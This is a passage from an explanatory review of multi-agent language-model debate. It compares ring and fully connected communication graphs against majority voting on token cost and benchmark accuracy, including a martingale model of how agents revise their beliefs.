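In larger groups, a ring can take more extra rounds before it loses its savings in input. If 20 fully connected agents would agree in round 3, the limit for a ring is 9.7 extra rounds. An answer needs ten updates to reach everyone on a ring of 20, so agreement would come in round 11, eight rounds later. The ring would still use less input, but the debate would take almost four times as many rounds.

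The savings that Li and colleagues report do not account for the extra tokens that slow agreement can require, because all their debates ran for five rounds whether or not the agents had agreed. When the number of rounds is fixed, slow agreement uses no extra tokens, but the agents may vote before a correct answer has spread.

Waiting for consensus is riskier on a ring, where some debates may never reach it. With a limit of ten rounds, a deadlocked ring of six agents would use 3,300 input tokens per agent, more than twice as many as the fully connected group that agreed in round 3. Stopping the ring after round 4 and taking a vote would use only 1,200. In most of the nine-agent arrangements above, the vote was correct even though the agents never agreed, so waiting for consensus would have used more tokens without changing the answer.

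## Does sparse debate beat a vote without debate?

Sparse debate has not reliably beaten a vote among independent answers, even when the debate used several times as many tokens. In tests by Choi and colleagues, debate on a ring scored higher than a vote among the same number of agents in 3 of 14 comparisons and lower in 11. Debates among different models, or among agents that report well-calibrated confidence, may do better. A fair test has to give the vote the same models and the same number of tokens.

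Most experiments on communication graphs compare a sparse debate with a fully connected one. This is a weak test, because the fully connected debate may waste tokens. Motger and colleagues conclude that researchers adopted full connection by convention, without systematic comparison. In the earlier example of six agents and four rounds, the fully connected debate uses 15,000 tokens of input and output, the ring uses 9,600, and a vote among the six first answers uses 1,500. If all three are equally accurate, the ring saves 36% of the fully connected debate's tokens and the vote saves 90%.

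### What an equal-token vote requires

A vote among the first answers shows whether the later rounds add anything. It does not show whether those rounds are the best use of the tokens, because the same tokens could buy more independent answers. With n agents, R rounds, k peer answers per revision, a prompt of q tokens and answers of a tokens, a debate's input and output would pay for

n × [R + (R − 1)ka / (q + a)]

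independent answers. The R in the brackets covers the answers that each agent writes, and the other term covers the peer answers it reads. For the ring in the example, this gives 6 × (4 + 3 × 200/250), or 38 answers. The number depends on what the experimenter counts.

| Tokens counted | Cost of one independent answer | Answers the ring would buy | Answers the fully connected debate would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
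| Input only | 150 | 48 | 84 |
| Input and answers | 250 | 38 | 60 |
| Input, answers and 2,000 private reasoning tokens per turn | 2,250 | 25 | 28 |
| Price without reasoning, with output at five times the input price | 650 | 29 | 37 |

Li and colleagues gave self-consistency six samples. By this standard, a five-round ring with these text lengths would use as many tokens as 49 samples. Self-consistency scored 2.4 to 7.5 points below debate, but the two methods were not compared at equal token budgets.

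However, each extra sample adds less than the one before. If the correlation between the agents' correctness is 0.3, six answers are worth 2.4 independent votes and 38 answers are worth 3.1. More samples also make the vote settle on the model's most common answer, which lowers accuracy on questions where that answer is wrong. An equal-token vote may therefore be only slightly better than a vote among six.

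Ferreira and colleagues found debate and voting about equally accurate with the same number of answers written for each, but they did not count the tokens the models read. Matching total tokens would have given the vote over three times as many answers.

### Voting against debate on seven benchmarks

In their five-agent tests with small Qwen and Llama models, Choi and colleagues also took a majority vote without debate. The sparse graph was a ring, according to their appendix. The table shows the accuracy of the vote without debate, in percent, and the change in percentage points after two rounds of revision.

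| Test | Qwen, vote | Fully connected | Ring | Llama, vote | Fully connected | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.0 | −23.0 | −15.0 | 89.0 | −7.0 | −4.0 |
| GSM8K | 94.0 | −5.3 | −3.7 | 87.3 | −8.0 | −6.0 |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 79.4 | +1.1 | +1.1 | 82.0 | −3.3 | −1.8 |
| MMLU, formal logic | 54.0 | +1.6 | −6.3 | 51.6 | +0.8 | −4.8 |
| HellaSwag | 80.3 | 0.0 | −0.7 | 69.3 | −1.7 | −1.7 |
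| CommonsenseQA | 83.0 | +2.7 | +0.7 | 78.0 | −5.3 | −2.3 |
| Preference labels | 48.7 | +1.0 | −1.3 | 49.7 | +2.7 | +3.0 |
| All questions together | 76.6 | −1.4 | −2.1 | 72.4 | −3.1 | −2.1 |

Choi and colleagues do not report token counts, but a debate with two revisions writes three times as many answers as the vote, and its agents also read their peers' answers. The standard error is about 1.5 points, so the ring could be as accurate as the vote, but it is unlikely to be more than a point better.

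Most of the loss comes from arithmetic and GSM8K. On the other five tests together, the ring scores 0.7 points below the vote with Qwen and 1.1 below it with Llama, while fully connected debate with Qwen scores 1.2 points above the vote.

Choi and colleagues also tested a central agent that combines its peers' answers into a new response every round. It averaged 65.5% across the seven benchmarks with Qwen and 60.9% with Llama, while a single agent averaged 72.1% and 62.0%. With three GPT-4 agents on four of the benchmarks, the vote and the fully connected debate scored within about one percentage point of each other after two revisions.

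Whether debate beats a vote can depend on how a program extracts the final answers. When Choi and colleagues told agents to put their answers in a fixed format, the Qwen vote beat the fully connected debate on GSM8K by 94.0% to 88.7%. When they used the extraction method from Du and colleagues' original experiments, the debate won by 75.3% to 67.0%. They suggest that earlier findings in favor of debate, including Li and colleagues', may partly reflect correct answers that a program failed to extract.

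### A model in which debate changes nothing on average

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model of how agents revise their answers. An agent gives every possible answer a weight, and its chance of writing an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. In each revision, the agent adds 1 to the weight of its own answer and, for each other agent it reads, 1 to the weight of that agent's answer.

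Suppose five identical agents each put a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on a wrong one. Each agent's belief in the right answer, meaning the probability that it gives that answer, is 0.7. On a fully connected graph, an agent sees five answers, of which 3.5 are right on average, so its new belief averages (7 + 3.5) / (10 + 5) = 0.7, the same as before. In a single debate, the belief rises to 0.8 if all five answers are right and falls to 0.6 if only two are.

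In general, if an agent has a belief p and a total weight S, and it sees m answers from agents with the same belief, its expected new belief is

(Sp + mp) / (S + m) = p.

According to Choi and colleagues, voting accounts for essentially all of the gain over a single agent, because debate doesn't change agents' beliefs on average. In their account, beliefs during a debate follow a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a series of fair bets.

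The theorem covers only the agents' individual beliefs, so the accuracy of their vote can still change. In the example, a vote among the five agents is right 83.7% of the time before the debate and 82.6% after one revision. Accuracy falls because the agents have read the same answers and are more often wrong together. If each agent starts with a belief of 0.3 instead, the vote's accuracy rises from 16.3% to 17.4%.

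The model also assumes that agents only count answers, so a sound argument carries no more weight than a faulty one. If agents can recognise sound reasoning, right answers should become more common. Researchers disagree about debate mainly over whether real language models can do this reliably.

### The martingale on a ring

The proof holds only if each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads, including itself. This condition is met on a fully connected graph of identical agents, where every agent sees the same answers. Choi and colleagues show that it can fail on a ring of four agents.

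Each agent starts with a weight of 1 on the right answer and a total weight of 2, so its belief in the right answer is 0.5. Suppose only agent 1 gives the right answer in round 1. Each agent's update uses three answers, its own and those of its two neighbours. For agents 1, 2 and 4, one of the three is right, so their belief becomes (1 + 1) / (2 + 3) = 0.4. For agent 3, opposite agent 1, none is right, so its belief becomes 1/5 = 0.2. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the same rule once more.

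| Agent | Right answers seen | Belief after the first revision | Expected belief after the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 3 | 0.40 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 1 of 3 | 0.40 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.20 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 0.40 | 0.375 |
| Average | | 0.35 | 0.350 |

Agent 3's belief in the right answer should rise, because both its neighbours have a higher belief in it. Agents 2 and 4 should lose some belief, because they read agent 3, whose belief is lower. The individual beliefs are no longer martingales, but their average stays at 0.35, so the ring has only moved belief from some agents to others.

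The ring also gives agents no advantage before the debate begins. All four have the same starting belief, and each revision replaces an agent's belief with a weighted average of beliefs whose expected value is 0.5, so the expected value stays at 0.5 in every round. The same is true of any fixed graph of identical agents, so in this model the links affect how beliefs spread but not how often an agent is right on average.

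Choi and colleagues tested the prediction with real debates on a ring, using the 126 formal-logic questions. At each of three points in a debate, they measured the agents' average accuracy, then ran the next round five times. Accuracy changed by between −0.5 and +2.3 percentage points and rose in five of the six comparisons. The small changes fit an approximate martingale, but 126 questions from a single benchmark are too few to rule out a slight upward trend.

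Accuracy in fully connected debates changed more than Choi and colleagues' description of "essentially flat" curves suggests. The average accuracy of the Qwen agents on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over five rounds. The curves also appear to start after the first revision, which may hide the largest change. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent scored 81.4%, but the debating agents averaged 54.0% at the first point on the curve. A model in which beliefs do not change on average cannot explain this drop, but badly formatted answers might.

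### Giving right answers more influence

If Choi and colleagues' model is roughly correct, debate can beat a vote only when right answers influence agents more than wrong ones do. They tested two simple ways to achieve this. In the first, an agent keeps its answer whenever it matches the previous round's majority. In the second, an agent adopts the majority answer with 30% probability.

On the ring with Qwen, these two rules raised average accuracy after two revisions from 73.2% to 75.3% and 75.1%. The vote without debate scored 76.9%, so the rules recovered about half of the accuracy lost in the debate. On the fully connected graph, neither rule beat the vote's average either.

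They also tried a rule that freezes an agent's answer as soon as it is right, which is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the right answer. The ring then averaged 82.4%, which gives an idea of how much debate could gain if agents never abandoned a right answer. The figure is too optimistic, because agents with wrong answers can keep guessing until they happen to be right. On the preference labels, which have only two options, the rule raised accuracy from 47.3% to 63.3%.

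### Comparisons by other researchers

Before Choi and colleagues' experiments, Smit and colleagues (2024) found in *Should We Be Going MAD?* that debate did not reliably outperform other ways of combining several answers, and that its results depended heavily on settings such as the number of rounds. They concentrated on medical questions.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, broadened the test to five debate methods, nine benchmarks and four models. (They are not the group that developed AgentPrune.) They gave each debate method about six model calls per question. No method did significantly better than a single step-by-step answer in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The table shows their results for GPT-4o-mini on the seven benchmarks where a vote is possible, using Du and colleagues' method for the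 debate.

| Benchmark | One direct answer | One step-by-step answer | Vote among step-by-step answers | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.3 | 80.7 | 82.1 | 74.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 58.1 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 62.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.5 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 80.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 88.3 | 93.5 | 93.9 | 90.8 |
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 63.9 | 66.4 | 67.1 | 64.3 |
| GSM8K | 91.1 | 93.6 | 95.7 | 94.9 |
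| MATH | 71.7 | 72.9 | 74.0 | 75.4 |
| Average | 74.0 | 79.0 | 80.4 | 77.7 |

The vote beats the debate on every benchmark except MATH, but only the voting agents were told to think step by step. That instruction alone adds 15 points on MMLU. The debate gains an average of 3.7 points over one direct answer, while the vote gains 1.4 over one step-by-step answer. Zhang and colleagues report that the instruction also improves debates, so the table overstates the advantage of voting.

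They also compared the methods by tokens used. Self-consistency became more accurate with more samples. With a larger budget, debate either did not improve steadily or improved but remained less accurate than self-consistency at a similar number of tokens.

Nguyen and colleagues compared a vote without debate to a fully connected debate in 980 settings, using five open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters and matching the two methods on group size and context window. The vote was at least as accurate in 93% of the settings. After accounting for chance, the vote was better in 57%, debate was better in 0.5%, and the rest showed no clear difference. The vote also used fewer tokens because the debates included a round of revision.

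The size of the window explains much of the gap. The vote led by 42 points with a window of 1,200 tokens, because debating agents had too little room left to reason, but by less than a point with 6,000 tokens or more. Nguyen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wunderlich and colleagues (2026) in which debate did better than the vote when each agent had its own context.

Their theory gives a condition for debate to win. Reading must raise the highest accuracy an agent can reach, by an amount written Δp, enough to make up for the lost room:

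Δp × φ(debate) > p × [φ(alone) − φ(debate)].

Let p be the highest accuracy an agent can reach alone, and φ the share of its highest accuracy that it achieves with the room it has in its context window. Suppose p is 80% and φ is 0.95 for an agent alone, 0.90 on a ring and 0.60 on a fully connected graph. The gain in highest accuracy from reading other agents' messages, Δp, would then have to exceed 4.4 points on the ring and 47 points on the fully connected graph. A ring therefore has a much better chance of beating the vote when the window is small. However, Nguyen and colleagues measured small and sometimes negative values of Δp.

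Besides a vote, another low-token alternative to debate is to have agents revise their own answers in isolation. In *The Cost of Consensus*, agents that did this performed at least about as well as debating agents, which used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

### Can a better debate beat the vote?

Defenders of debate reply that most of these tests use copies of one model, which gain little from one another's answers. Zhang and colleagues, who share this view, changed Du and colleagues' method so that each response came from either GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B, chosen at random. The mixed debate averaged 76.7% across all nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% and 69.9% for the two single-model debates.

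The mixed debate scores 2.4 points higher than the better single-model debate, but this does not show that a mixed debate beats a vote. On the seven benchmarks in the table, the mixed debate averages 80.0%, while the vote among GPT-4o-mini's answers averages 80.4%. A vote among answers from both models would be a more informative baseline, since it would benefit from the same variety without the models reading each other's answers.

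Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, accept Choi and colleagues' analysis and try to change the conditions it depends on. Their first method makes the agents' initial answers more varied. It samples more candidate answers than there are agents, then picks a set with as many different answers as possible. This makes it more likely that at least one agent starts with the right answer.

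On easy questions, the same step can weaken a correct majority. Suppose ten candidates answer the question about Mara's pens, and seven correctly write 7, two write 9 and one writes 12. A varied set of five must include all three answers, so the share of right answers falls from 70% to 60% or 40%. Zhu and colleagues' proof that variety helps assumes that a debate's chance of success never falls as the number of different answers grows. A vote given the same number of tokens as the debate would also count all ten candidates.

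Their second method adds a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each answer. They train the model with rewards for being right, for being confident when right and unsure when wrong, and for using its peers' scores well. In the belief model, well-calibrated scores give right answers extra weight. For example, the earlier agent with weights of 7 and 3 might read ten answers, seven of them right. If all answers count equally, its belief in the right answer stays at 14/20, or 0.70. If each right answer counts 0.8 and each wrong one 0.5, that belief rises to 12.6/17.1, or 0.74.

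Zhu and colleagues report that their methods consistently outperform both standard debate and majority voting on six benchmarks. Their use of confidence scores counters the martingale argument, which assumes that all answers count equally. But such scores can also weight a vote without debate, so measuring the value of the debate itself requires a comparison with a confidence-weighted vote.

*Free-MAD* (2025) drops the aim of consensus, partly to reduce the pressure on agents to conform. In theory, it needs only one round of debate, while other methods generally take two or three to build agreement. A shorter debate uses fewer tokens, so it has to beat a vote among fewer independent answers. In the six-agent example, a ring with one revision uses as many tokens as 16 independent answers, compared with 38 for the four-round ring.

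Agents could also communicate only on some questions. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, compared independent voting with a full debate, a chain, a hub and a tree on five benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro. They trained a small model to estimate how likely each arrangement's answer was to be right. Choosing the arrangement with the highest estimate for each question gave higher accuracy than using the best single arrangement throughout. But this method requires running all five arrangements on every question before choosing one, so it uses the tokens of all five.

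Their work also shows that communication can make a group seem more accurate than it is. Among independent agents on GSM8K, the share of votes for the winning answer understated the group's accuracy. Among agents communicating in a chain on TruthfulQA, it overstated accuracy because they had copied one another's mistakes. A user who decides which answers to check by the size of the majority would trust the chain's answers too much.

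### What is left to gain

In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Luna scored within two points of the maximum on GSM8K, so the benchmark is no longer very useful for testing debate. If two methods differ on 2% of questions, a test with 100 questions has a margin of error of 2.8 points, which is larger than any possible gain. Using the full test set of 1,319 questions would reduce the margin to 0.8 points.

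Harder benchmarks leave more room for improvement, and Zhu and colleagues found that debate helps more on them, because the agents' first answers differ more. Zhang and colleagues add that most benchmark questions depend on a single piece of knowledge, which an agent either has or lacks. They recommend testing debate on problems that require different kinds of knowledge. But difficulty alone does not ensure that debate helps. Formal logic was among the hardest tests for both of Choi and colleagues' models, and the ring scored about five or six points lower than the vote on it.

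There is little evidence on models that reason at length. Ferreira and colleagues tested some such models, but only in fully connected debates. Liu and colleagues compared fully connected debates only with debates in groups. Wang and colleagues tested a ring, but its GPT-5.6 Luna agents probably reasoned very little. None of the three experiments compares a ring of agents that reason at length with a vote that uses the same number of tokens.

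For such models, whether they debate or vote affects the cost far more than which graph they use. With 2,000 private reasoning tokens per turn, the four-round ring costs as much as 25 independent answers, and the fully connected debate costs as much as 28. A vote among six independent answers costs less than a quarter as much as either debate.
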